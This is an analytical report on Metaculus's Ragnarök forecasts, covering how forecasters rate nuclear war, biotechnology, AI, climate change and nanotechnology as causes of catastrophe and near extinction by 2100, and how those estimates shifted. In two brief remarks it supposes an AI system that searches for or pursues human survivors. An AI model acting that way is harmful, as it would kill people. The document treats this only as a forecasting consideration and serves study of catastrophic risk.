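# Metaculus Ragnarök forecasts for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and nanotechnology

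## What the questions ask and how each cause gets its number

The Ragnarök Question Series is a set of forecasting questions about whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, what would cause it, and whether it would kill nearly everyone. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, started the series in October 2018 on Metaculus, a website that collects probability estimates from the public. Ragnarök is the end of the world in Norse myth.

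The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Anyone with an account can enter a probability on an open question and revise it until the question closes. Forecasters build up a score as outcomes become known, instead of trading shares as they would on a prediction market. Each question's resolution criteria define in advance what will count as a yes, and they override the background text beside them.

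Besiroglu wrote on the series' Metaculus results page that its purpose was partly "to identify potential causes of our collective demise". According to the introduction to the first question, humanity has lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural disease for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred, but technology creates dangers that humanity has no such record of surviving. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Besiroglu also pointed forecasters to two indirect arguments: the Doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from how many people have lived so far, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations.

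The questions use two thresholds. A global catastrophe is a fall in the human population of at least 10% within any period of five years or less. A near extinction is a global catastrophe that goes on to reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a global catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 800 million, and a near extinction would leave about 400 million or fewer. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the death tolls of the two world wars in the range of 10 million to 100 million. The top of that range is about an eighth of the loss that would count as a global catastrophe today.

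The five-year window matters as much as the percentage. A population that shrank by 1% a year for 50 years would lose about two-fifths of its people without meeting the definition, because it would lose only about 5% in any five years. This affects climate change most, because much of its harm builds up over decades.

### The questions and their dates

Besiroglu opened the series on 11 October 2018 with the overall question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%?* The other questions are conditional. In one question for each cause, forecasters estimate the probability that the cause is to blame if a global catastrophe occurs. In another, they estimate the probability that a catastrophe from that cause becomes a near extinction. This report calls the first probability the cause's share and the second its severity.

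| Question | Opened |
|---|---|
| Overall: a global catastrophe by 2100 | 11 October 2018 |
| Share: nuclear war | 13 October 2018 |
| Share: biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | 13 October 2018 |
| Share: human-made climate change or geoengineering | 13 October 2018 |
| Share: nanotechnology failure mode | 13 October 2018 |
| Share: artificial intelligence failure mode | October 2018 |
| Share: naturally occurring pandemics | 24 November 2021 |
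| Share: "other risks" | 29 December 2021 |

The severity questions opened later than the share questions, except the one for "other risk" (2021), which opened on the same day as its share question. The nuclear severity question opened on 22 November 2018 and Metaculus' question on AI (2019) on 13 January 2019. Natural pandemics had no severity question until Metaculus (2024) opened one on 3 April 2024, so Besiroglu's tables of 2022 and 2023 give no near-extinction figure for them. The table of February 2021 predates two of the share questions, so it could not include those two causes.

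Some of the questions cover more than one risk. Metaculus' climate question (2018) combines climate change with geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), so a disaster caused by an attempt to cool the planet would count as well as one caused by warming. Readers can't tell from the forecast how forecasters divided the risk between the two. Metaculus' biotechnology question (2018) covers engineered organisms in general, not only pathogens. The matching severity question has a less specific title, which refers to a "global biological catastrophe". Its background text discusses natural outbreaks such as the 1918 influenza as well as engineered ones, so a forecaster could reasonably have had either in mind.

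"Failure mode" is Besiroglu's term for a technology going catastrophically wrong. For nanotechnology, the background text draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who warned in 1986 of microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume the biosphere. In the series, an AI failure mode is a catastrophe due mainly to the deployment of AI systems. The nuclear questions cover nuclear winter as well as blast and radiation. The background text on severity describes how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail, and most ways a nuclear war could lead to near extinction would involve famine. "Other risks" covers everything else, which would include the asteroids and supervolcanoes mentioned in the introduction.

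### From a share to a probability

A share is not the chance of a catastrophe from that cause. A 22% share for nuclear war means that nuclear war would be to blame in 22% of the futures that contain a global catastrophe, and most futures may contain none. Besiroglu's calculation on the Metaculus results page therefore has two steps:

- probability of a catastrophe from a cause = overall probability × share
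- probability of near extinction from that cause = probability of a catastrophe from it × severity

In August 2025, Metaculus' Community Prediction, the aggregate forecast shown on its question pages, was 35% for the overall question. That same year, it was 22% for the nuclear share in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and 5% for the nuclear severity question (2018). These forecasts imply a 35% × 22% = 7.7% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and a 7.7% × 5% ≈ 0.4% chance of a near extinction that begins with such a catastrophe.

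Forecasters disagreed more than the decimal places suggest. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 60% on the overall question and from 12% to 38% on the nuclear share. Multiplying the two lower figures together gives 1.2%, and doing the same with the two upper figures gives 22.8%.

The 7.7% figure is a product of medians, so it may not be any forecaster's opinion. The overall question had 398 forecasters, the nuclear share question 272 and the nuclear severity question 196, and these were not all the same people. Multiplying medians also does not account for how a person's answers are related. For example, if many of those who put the overall probability at 60% did so because they fear AI, they would give nuclear war a small share. A single question on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would have captured that relationship.

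The shares do not add up to 100% either. The seven Community Predictions in 2025 totalled about 114%, including 28% for AI and 2% for nanotechnology (both from Metaculus' nanotechnology page, 2018), 9% for natural pandemics (2021) and 20.6% for "other risks" (2021). Some excess is legitimate, since two catastrophes with different causes could happen this century. But the simpler explanation is that different people answered separate questions, and Metaculus does not reconcile their answers. Scaling the shares down to total 100% would lower the nuclear share to about 19% and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 7.7% to 6.7%, a small change compared with the spread of opinion.

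Metaculus's scoring also gives forecasters little incentive to answer these questions carefully, though they may do so anyway. When the assumption behind a question turns out false, Metaculus annuls the question and scores nobody on it. The share questions assume that a global catastrophe occurs, and on the 2025 figures there is a 65% chance that none will. The severity questions depend on even less likely events.

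### The two aggregates

Metaculus has combined forecasts on these questions in two ways, and the choice between them can change a figure severalfold.

The Community Prediction is a weighted median that favours recent forecasts. Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest), and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. As a rule of thumb, about √N people have to enter or change a forecast before the Community Prediction moves much, or about 20 people for the overall question, which has 398 forecasters.

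Metaculus gives a forecast less weight as newer ones arrive, but it can still stay in the aggregate for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime if the forecaster has not renewed it. For a question open from 2018 to 2100, that is about eight years.

Using a median also keeps a minority with extreme views from skewing the result, which matters a great deal where most people answer near zero. In October 2024 the severity question for climate change had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 6.6%. The median describes the typical forecaster. The mean is higher because a few forecasters thought a climate catastrophe quite likely to reach the severity the question asks about.

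The second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, weights forecasters by their track record and corrects for habits such as overconfidence. Besiroglu used it for the 2022 and 2023 tables. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, leaving only a historical record in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. Figures from 2025 onward are therefore Community Predictions, and comparing them with the earlier tables mixes a change of method with any change of opinion. For example, the forecast chance of a nuclear catastrophe was 2.86% in Besiroglu's September 2023 table and 7.7% on the 2025 Community Predictions, but this difference does not show that concern about nuclear war nearly tripled.

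*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* gives the chance of a 95% loss of population implied by the series as 12.16% from the Community Predictions and 3.66% from the Metaculus Prediction. The lower figure equals the sum of the near-extinction column in Besiroglu's September 2023 table, so the two figures may come from different dates, and some of the gap may be a real shift in opinion. The aggregation method still accounts for part of it. In the early 2020s, when the Community Prediction on the overall question was 24%, the Metaculus Prediction was lower, probably because people with strong records gave lower probabilities than the rest of the crowd.

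There is little evidence that the track-record figure, the Metaculus Prediction, is better than the Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better, and a difference of 0.001 is negligible. Those questions also had answers within a few years, and nobody has a track record on catastrophes eighty years out.

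### Adding the causes together

To get a total across all causes, Besiroglu assumed that the catastrophes are independent: that one of them happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one is then 1 minus the chance of escaping them all:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where each p is the probability of a catastrophe from one cause.

The catastrophes are unlikely to be independent, as Besiroglu acknowledged. A climate disaster could set off a war between nuclear powers, and a war could wreck the hospitals and laboratories needed to contain a pandemic. If catastrophes tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, because more of the bad futures contain several. But a near extinction in 2050 would leave few people for a second catastrophe to kill, and to the extent that one event rules out another, the chance of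 at least one rises towards the plain sum.

The independence assumption also doesn't fit how the p's were calculated. Each p is a share of the overall probability, so if every catastrophe has one cause and only one happens, the shares must add up to the whole. Applied to the seven 2025 Community Predictions, the independence formula gives 34%, close to the overall 35%, but only because two errors roughly cancel. The shares add up to more than 100%, and the formula subtracts for overlaps between causes. With the shares scaled to 100%, the formula gives about 30%, five points below the overall figure. The overall question already gives the chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

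A similar shortcut works for near extinction. Metaculus' *If a global catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population* covers severity regardless of cause. Its Community Prediction was 10% in early 2025, from only 38 forecasters. Multiplying that by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives 3.5%. If the total is built from the separate causes instead, assuming they are independent makes little difference, because overlaps between such small probabilities are tiny. The September 2023 figures give 3.65% with the independence formula and 3.66% by addition.

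## The chance of a catastrophe from each cause, and how it moved

Between 2021 and 2023, AI rose from third to first among the causes that forecasters thought most likely to bring about a global catastrophe by 2100. The estimates for biotechnology, climate change and nanotechnology fell at each update, while the estimate for nuclear war fell and then rose part of the way back. The figures are Metaculus Predictions, which Besiroglu posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021) and updated twice.

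| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| AI | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Natural pandemics | – | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| "Other risks" | – | 1.36% | 1.52% |

The post presents the June 2022 figures as the original ones, but it went up on 10 February 2021, and Besiroglu announced an update in a comment in June 2022. An audio version of Besiroglu's original text has the earlier set, with a total of 13.85%. In May 2021 Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, commented under the post that the separate risks came to about 14%, so the first set was online by then and almost certainly dates from February.

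The current version also puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 17%, which doesn't match its table. The September 2023 figures give 12.16% with the independence formula and 12.7% by simple addition. The June 2022 figures give only 9.3%, so the 17% isn't left over from that update either. The current version still describes nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe. That was true in 2021, but by September 2023 the figure for AI was more than twice the one for nuclear war.

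*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* gives a Community Prediction of 12.16% for near extinction. This figure is probably mislabelled, because it matches the one for a catastrophe. If so, the difference between it and the 3.66% beside it reflects the difference between a catastrophe and a near extinction, and is not evidence about the two methods of aggregation.

### The ranking apart from the overall level

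Each figure in the table is the overall probability multiplied by a share. If forecasters become more optimistic about the century, every cause's figure falls by the same proportion, even if nobody has changed their mind about nuclear weapons. Dividing each figure by the sum of the figures for the five original causes removes this effect.

That sum was 14.6% in February 2021, 7.8% in June 2022 and 10.6% in September 2023. AI's share of it rose from 27% to 39% and then to 58%. Nuclear war's share fell from 29% to 24%, then rose to 27%. Biotechnology's share was 29%, then 28%, then 14%, and climate change's share fell from 12% to 7% and then to zero.

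So the AI estimate rose relative to the others even while it was falling. Between the first two readings it fell by about a quarter, while the estimates for nuclear war and biotechnology fell by about half and those for climate change and nanotechnology fell by 70%. These falls came before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the AI estimate doubled, the nuclear war estimate rose by about half and the biotechnology estimate fell by about a third.

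The distinction also matters for a complaint about the forecasters' motives. Under Besiroglu's post, a forum user, Linch, quoted a half-joking Metaculus comment that the best strategy on human extinction is to enter the lowest probability allowed, since nobody will be around to collect points if it happens. Another user, Pablo, replied that the points are worth almost nothing anyway. Pablo put the chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 at 6%, that a given user is alive at 1%, and that such a user still cares at 15%, which comes to roughly one in 10,000. If some forecasters follow this strategy on the overall question, they lower the estimate for every cause in proportion and don't change the ranking, whereas on a share question they would distort it.

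### Shares in the Community Prediction

The Metaculus Prediction's record ends in 2024, but the Community Prediction covers a longer period. The table gives each cause's share, with approximate dates. The early 2021 dates are inferred from other questions open at the time, such as one on who would win the Super Bowl that February.

| Cause | Early February 2021 | Late 2024 | 2025 | Forecasters, 2025 | Middle half |
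|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | 35% (October) | 28% (November) | 434 | 15–75% (January 2025) |
| Biotechnology | 26% | 27% | 22.8% (autumn) | 225 | 15–35% (mid-2025) |
| Nuclear war | 25% | 26% (October) | 22% (mid-2025) | 272 | 12–38% (mid-2025) |
| "Other risks" | – | 20.6% (December) | 20.6% (October) | 33 | 10–25% (December 2024) |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 15% | 5% (October) | 10% (October) | 283 | 2–40% (August 2025) |
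| Natural pandemics | – | – | 9% (October) | 77 | 5–17% (January 2025) |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 3% (December) | 2% (November) | 183 | 1–5% (December 2024) |

The two aggregates can be compared in early February 2021, using figures from within days of each other. The Community Prediction of 25% on the overall question implies a 6.3% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, compared with 4.18% for the track-record aggregate in Besiroglu's table. The corresponding figures are 6.5% and 4.18% for biotechnology, 5.5% and 3.99% for AI, 3.8% and 1.71% for climate change, and 0.8% and 0.57% for nanotechnology. The Community Prediction is higher for every cause, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, but both aggregates put nuclear war, biotechnology and AI close together, with climate change and nanotechnology well behind.

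In the Community Prediction, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe rose from 6.3% in early 2021 to 7.7% in 2025. The overall probability of a catastrophe also rose, to 35%, and forecasters attributed a slightly smaller share of it to nuclear war. On the same basis, biotechnology rose from 6.5% to 8.0% and AI from 5.5% to 9.8%, while climate change fell from 3.8% to 3.5% and nanotechnology stayed below 1%. Most of the increase for nuclear war and biotechnology therefore reflects greater pessimism about the century overall.

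AI also leads by much less in the Community Prediction than in Besiroglu's last table, from September 2023. Its share among the five original causes was 24% in early 2021, 36% in late 2024 and 33% in 2025, compared with 58% in the table. None of these Community Prediction figures is from 2023, so AI's share could have been higher then.

AI's share has been falling since early 2025. On Metaculus' AI question, it was 36.9% in January 2025 with 380 forecasters, 30% when the question had 384, and 25% by about June 2026 with 468. The June 2026 share is only three points above the early 2021 figure. If the overall probability was still 35%, a 25% share would mean an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe, compared with 5.5% in early 2021. The other causes' figures stop in 2025, so it is unclear whether AI still led in June 2026.

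Small changes in these shares mean little. Between mid-January and early February 2021, the climate share rose from 10% to 15% while forecasters entered only eight new predictions. The biotechnology share fell from 27% in late 2024, with 219 forecasters, to 23% around January 2025, with 220. One new forecaster is unlikely to have moved the median by four points, so some of the earlier forecasters had probably revised their answers. But a few revisions are weak evidence that opinion about engineered pathogens had changed.

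### Where forecasters agree and where they don't

**Nuclear war.** The nuclear share has been the steadiest of the large ones. In October 2024 its mean on Metaculus' nuclear question was 30.3%, not far above the median of 26%, so a minority with extreme views wasn't shifting the mean much in either direction. Forecasters expect most uses of nuclear weapons to fall well short of a global catastrophe. In mid-2025, on a question that Metaculus lists beside the series, they gave a 28% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050. That is more than three times the 7.7% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, even though the catastrophe question covers another fifty years.

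The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, according to Michael Aird's database of existential-risk estimates. The two Metaculus aggregates were close to that in early 2021, at 4.18% and 6.3%. The estimates aren't for the same event, since Ord's period runs about twenty years longer and a full-scale war might kill fewer than one person in ten, the threshold for the Metaculus forecasts.

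**Biotechnology and natural pandemics.** Forecasters considered engineered organisms about 2.5 times as likely as natural disease to cause a catastrophe in both Besiroglu's September 2023 table and the 2025 Community Predictions, down from 4.3 times in June 2022. Besiroglu treated the two as separate causes, which affects the ranking. Their combined share was about 32% in autumn 2025, more than AI's 28%. In the September 2023 table, their combined figure was 2.14%, about a third of AI's.

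**Climate change.** Forecasters disagree widely about climate change. In October 2024, the median share on Metaculus' climate question was 5% and the mean was 18.5%, from 261 forecasters. By August 2025, the median had risen to 10%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2% to 40%. The upper end of that range was higher than for nuclear war (38%) or biotechnology (35%).

This may partly reflect disagreement about what "due to" means. If warming causes crop failures that lead to wars, some forecasters might attribute the deaths to climate change and others to the wars. The five-year window favours a lower forecast, because it excludes a slow decline, however large. The question allows both views, and a median that falls between them can shift a good deal when a few more people answer.

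The 0.00% in the September 2023 table is harder to accept. To round to 0.00%, a probability must be below one in 20,000. If the overall probability of a catastrophe was 10% or more, the climate share was under 0.05%, a hundredth of the lowest Community Prediction in the table above. The Metaculus Prediction both weights and adjusts forecasts, and an adjustment that lowers small probabilities could account for some of this. It would be safer to read the entry as "very low according to the forecasters with the best records" than as zero.

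**Nanotechnology.** Forecasters agree more about this cause than about any other. The share was 3% in early 2021 and again in December 2024, when the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus' nanotechnology question ran from 1% to 5%. It was 2.5% in mid-2025, on a Metaculus page listing related questions, and 2% that November. Besiroglu's figures fall from 0.57% to 0.02%, a factor of nearly 30, but both place nanotechnology far behind the other technologies.

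**Other risks.** The share for causes not on the list is large but comes from very few forecasters. Todd suggested a question about such causes in May 2021, after noticing that the listed ones seemed to leave no room for anything else, and Besiroglu opened one that December. The Metaculus forecast was 20.6% in December 2024, from 30 forecasters, and still 20.6% in October 2025, from 33. Taken literally, that share implies a 7.2% chance of a catastrophe from an unlisted cause, nearly as high as the figure for nuclear war.

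### COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine

A pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power occurred while the series was running, and one might have expected them to change particular estimates.

COVID-19 was far too small to count as a global catastrophe. Metaculus calculated from *The Economist*'s estimates of the death toll that a 10% loss of population would be at least 40 times worse. The pandemic could reasonably have raised forecasts of a catastrophe, because governments handled it badly, or lowered them, because scientists developed vaccines within a year.

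The surviving figures don't show which effect was stronger, because they include no estimate of a pandemic catastrophe from before the outbreak. Besiroglu's February 2021 table came more than a year after the virus appeared, and the series had no question on natural pandemics until that November. *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) published results on 15 October 2019, but the figures a later writer quoted from Metaculus' results that year are for near extinction. The biotechnology estimate fell from 4.18% to 1.52% between 2021 and 2023. That decline began well into the pandemic, and the new question on natural disease may have contributed by making it clear to forecasters that ordinary outbreaks didn't belong under biotechnology.

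Two other Metaculus questions were open before the pandemic, but they provide little evidence of how it changed forecasts. One, in Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), asked whether a major natural pandemic would occur by 2026. It stood at 10%, from 238 forecasters, when it closed on 1 January 2020, just before COVID-19 spread around the world, so nobody could revise their forecast in response. The other asked whether there would be no living humans on 1 January 2100. Its median was 1% in July 2019, according to Aird, and still 1% in January 2021. This is weak evidence that the pandemic didn't greatly increase fear of extinction. But rounding to the nearest whole percent would hide a rise from 0.6% to 1.4%, and someone could become much more worried about a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity without thinking it would kill everyone.

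Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The nuclear estimate was 4.18% a year earlier and 1.87%, less than half that, nearly four months afterwards. It was 2.86% in September 2023. None of these readings is close to the date of the invasion.

Most of that fall came with a drop in the five-cause sum, which nearly halved by June 2022. If nuclear war had kept its 29% share of the sum, its estimate would still have fallen to 2.23%. The remaining 0.36 percentage points of the fall came from a decrease in nuclear war's share. About two-thirds of the later rise came with an increase in the sum, and the other third came from an increase in nuclear war's share.

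The invasion may still have raised the estimate. The table would look the same if the estimate had drifted down to 1.5% by January 2022 and the war had then pushed it up to 1.87%. The first two readings are sixteen months apart and the next two are fifteen months apart, and the forecasters changed in that time. There were nearly 2,000 predictions at the time of the original post and about 5,000 by the latest version. Attributing a change to the invasion would require readings from the days before and after 24 February 2022, and a check that the nuclear share moved while the other shares did not.

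Even a clear reaction to the invasion of Ukraine might have been small. A crisis that added 0.3 percentage points of risk in one year would raise a 4% estimate for the rest of the century to only about 4.3%, unless forecasters also concluded that later decades would be more dangerous. The Community Prediction shows little sign that they did. Nuclear war's share was 25% a year before the invasion and 26% in October 2024, in the war's third year.

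## How likely each catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone

In February 2021, forecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was slightly more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that AI was more than six times as likely to cause a near extinction. This is because they thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was much more likely to kill at least 95% of people. Their estimates of that chance have stayed below 10% for nuclear war, disease and climate change. For AI, the estimate was 68% in October 2024 and 22% by August 2025.

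The table gives the Community Prediction for each cause's severity.

| Cause | Early February 2021 | Autumn 2024 | Latest reading | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | – | – | 48% (November 2025) | 83 |
| AI | 51% | 68% (October) | 30% (autumn 2025) | 309 |
| "Other risks" | – | 22% (October) | 23.9% (October 2025) | 34 |
| Biological catastrophe | 5% | 8% (September) | 7% (2026) | 166 |
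| Nuclear war | 5% | 5% (October) | 5% (2025) | 196 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 2% | 1% (October) | 1% (August 2025) | 188 (October 2024) |
| Natural pandemics | – | – | 1% (2024 or later) | 18 |

### Who would survive

A near extinction requires about 7.8 billion deaths, more than nine times as many as a global catastrophe requires. A war or an epidemic could be by far the worst event in history and still kill far fewer people than that.

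**Nuclear war.** The nuclear severity question's background text cites models in which smoke blocks up to 70% of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35% in the Southern. Temperatures would stay low for several years. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, considered a nuclear winter that had left 800 million people alive. Rodriguez expected between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of them to survive on stored food, fishing and farming methods that don't depend on warm weather. They would need those methods for a decade at most.

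Much of that range is below 400 million, though, which would count as a near extinction. Rodriguez argues that somebody would survive, which is easier to show than that one person in twenty would. The 5% forecast makes sense mainly if most nuclear wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill far less than nine-tenths.

**Disease.** Rodriguez also considered a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact. The four billion survivors would probably maintain food, water and power supplies in at least some places. If those systems failed everywhere, several tens of millions of people would survive by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming once stored supplies ran out, but far more than 95% of humanity would have died.

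According to Metaculus's background text on biological severity, no known disease combines the worst properties of every disease. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, the 1918 influenza reached virtually every community, and chickenpox can infect over 95% of a population. Someone engineering a pathogen might combine such properties, which could explain why the severity forecast is 7% for biological catastrophes and 1% for natural pandemics. The background text also cites a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, in which participants put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.

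The same text extrapolates from past attacks to estimate the chance of one that kills more than five billion people at 0.0000014 a year, or about 0.01% by 2100. The 2025 forecasts imply a 0.64% chance of near extinction from biotechnology, about 60 times higher. Forecasters evidently don't think past attacks are a good guide to what engineered organisms could do.

**Climate change.** The background text on climate severity cites estimates of 2.6 to 4.8ºC of warming by 2100 if emissions continue unchecked, and describes the resulting planet as more precarious but still mostly habitable. It also mentions a small chance of much greater warming. The mean forecast on Metaculus was far above the median in October 2024, possibly because a few forecasters had that chance in mind.

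**Nanotechnology and AI.** Rodriguez's most general argument is that survivors would live in scattered groups. If 8 million people remained in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but not for machines that copied themselves across the planet or an AI system that searched for survivors.

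A nanotechnology accident would be unlikely to kill 800 million people, the 10% of humanity needed to count as a catastrophe, unless it involved self-replication. If it did, there is no obvious reason the death toll would stop at 10%. Drexler's self-copying machines could also poison the biosphere, burn it or block out sunlight. That may be why forecasters consider nanotechnology improbable but very lethal. But we would also expect a median near their 48% if people had no idea and entered something close to half, and only 83 people have answered.

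In the forecast, nanotechnology (2% share, 48% severity) is about as likely to cause near extinction as nuclear war (22% share, 5% severity).

### AI's lead in the track-record forecasts

Besiroglu's tables use the Metaculus Prediction to give the chance of near extinction from each cause. Metaculus computed the first set on 10 February 2021 from 1,820 predictions.

| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
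|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.88% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 0.29% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | – | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| "Other risks" | – | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| AI compared with the rest combined | 3.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.6 times |

The text of Besiroglu's post still gives the risk from AI as "at least 5-times" all other risks combined, and the total chance of near extinction as about 1.9%. Both fit the June 2022 forecasts. By September 2023, the forecast risk from AI was about 13 times that from the other listed causes combined, and the forecast total was 3.66%.

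AI's lead is almost entirely due to severity, meaning the near-extinction probability divided by the catastrophe probability. In September 2023 the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe was about twice that of a nuclear one and slightly below the total for all the other causes. Severity was 55% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. If AI had the same severity as nuclear war, its near-extinction probability would have been 0.13% instead of 3.39%, level with "other risks".

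*A Global Catastrophe This Century*, an essay Besiroglu wrote between the first and last of these tables, attributed 70% of the near-extinction risk to AI. Besiroglu thought AI's share of the risk of complete extinction might be even larger. The essay also mentions that the forecasts may be biased because people worried about catastrophes are more likely to make forecasts about them and keep them up to date.

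### The fall in AI's severity

In September 2024, the Metaculus Community Prediction that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone was 65%. In October, the median was 68% and the mean 60%, from 226 forecasters. By December, the prediction was 45%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a review of forecasts from about early 2025, gives 50%. The Community Prediction had dropped to 22% by August 2025 and was 30%, with 309 forecasters, around that autumn.

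These are all Community Predictions, so the change between aggregates can't explain the fall. Metaculus hasn't given a reason for it, but the way the site weights forecasts could account for much of it, even if nobody changed their mind. Between October 2024 and the 30% reading, 83 more people forecast on the question. The Community Prediction's formula gives the newest 83 of 309 forecasts about 93% of the weight, so the median would have fallen a long way if the newcomers were less pessimistic than earlier forecasters.

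Disagreement among forecasters made a large move in the median easier. In early 2025, a quarter of them gave 15% or less and another quarter gave 87.5% or more. With forecasts this far apart, a few people joining either group can shift the median a lot, as the rise from 22% to 30% also suggests.

The newcomers may still have had good reasons. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster through weapons, sabotage or infrastructure failure might well think it would kill a tenth of humanity rather than nearly everyone. As such disasters become easier to imagine, they could make up a larger share of the AI catastrophes that forecasters expect. But AI's share of all catastrophes was falling over the same period, so forecasters weren't simply adding smaller AI disasters to the ones they already feared.

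### The 2025 figures across causes

With the overall probability at 35%, the Community Predictions for 2025 give these chances of near extinction:

| Cause | Share | Severity | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 22% | 2.2% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Biotechnology | 22.8% | 8% | 0.64% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 48% | 0.34% |
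| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 1% | 0.03% |

The five named causes other than AI have a combined chance of about 1.4% of causing a near extinction, or 1.35% with the 7% biological severity that Metaculus showed in 2026. AI is about one and a half times as likely to cause one as all five together. The gap was far larger a year earlier, in October 2024, when the chance of near extinction from AI was about 7%, based on an overall probability of 30%, an AI share of about 35% and a severity of 68%.

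Including "other risks" raises the total for causes other than AI to about 3.1%, which is more than AI's 2.2%. Using the 30% severity from Metaculus' own AI page would raise AI to 2.9%, still slightly below that total. But the "other risks" figure comes from about 30 people, and the middle half of their severity forecasts on Metaculus ranged from 15% to 37%. In September 2023, forecasts from people with strong track records implied a severity of about 9% for these risks. At that level, the causes other than AI would total about 2.1%, just below AI's 2.2%.

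The inputs also come from different months and were never published together. The overall probability and AI's 22% severity are from August, nuclear war's share is from the middle of the year, and the shares for AI and nanotechnology are from November. The drop from 3.39% in the September 2023 table to 2.2% doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the earlier figure is a Metaculus Prediction.

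The 2025 figures for each cause add up to a 5.3% chance of near extinction, compared with 3.5% from the question on severity regardless of cause. Part of the difference is because the shares total more than 100%. The rest suggests that people who forecast each cause separately imagine worse outcomes than people who consider catastrophes in general.

### From near extinction to extinction

If 95% of people died, about 400 million would remain. Around 2023, Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, built a model to estimate how likely each cause was to kill everyone.

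Grilo began with the Community Predictions for the chance that a cause would kill at least 10% of humanity and the chance that it would kill at least 95%. These give probabilities for three ranges of population loss. For AI, the probability was 90.4% for a loss below 10%, 2.4% for one between 10% and 95%, and 7.2% for one above 95%. Grilo treated every size of loss within a range as equally likely.

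Grilo then used Rodriguez's guesses to derive the chance of extinction for each range of population loss. For a loss above 95%, the chance averages 25.1% if infrastructure and climate are intact and 55.1% if both are badly damaged. If only one is damaged, Grilo used the geometric mean of those two figures, 37.2%.

Grilo then guessed how likely each condition was after each kind of catastrophe. For AI, Grilo gave a 25% chance that both would be intact, 25% that both would be damaged and 50% that only one would be damaged. For nuclear war and nanotechnology, the chances were one-third for both damaged and two-thirds for only one. Grilo assumed that synthetic biology (engineered organisms) would leave both intact and that climate change would damage only one. For AI, these weights give a 38.7% chance that a loss above 95% ends in extinction. Multiplying that by 7.2% gives 2.78%, and the two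 lower ranges bring the total to 2.84%.

| Cause | Loss above 95% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.20% | 2.84% |
| Other | 1.69% | 0.70% |
| Nuclear war | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| Synthetic biology | 0.86% | 0.22% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Synthetic biology is more than twice as likely as nuclear war to kill 95% of people. It is less likely to kill everyone, but only because Grilo assumed that a pandemic would spare buildings and the climate. AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk in both columns. Besiroglu suggested that AI would dominate extinction risk even more than near-extinction risk, but the model couldn't have shown this because it has no term for an AI system that pursues the survivors.

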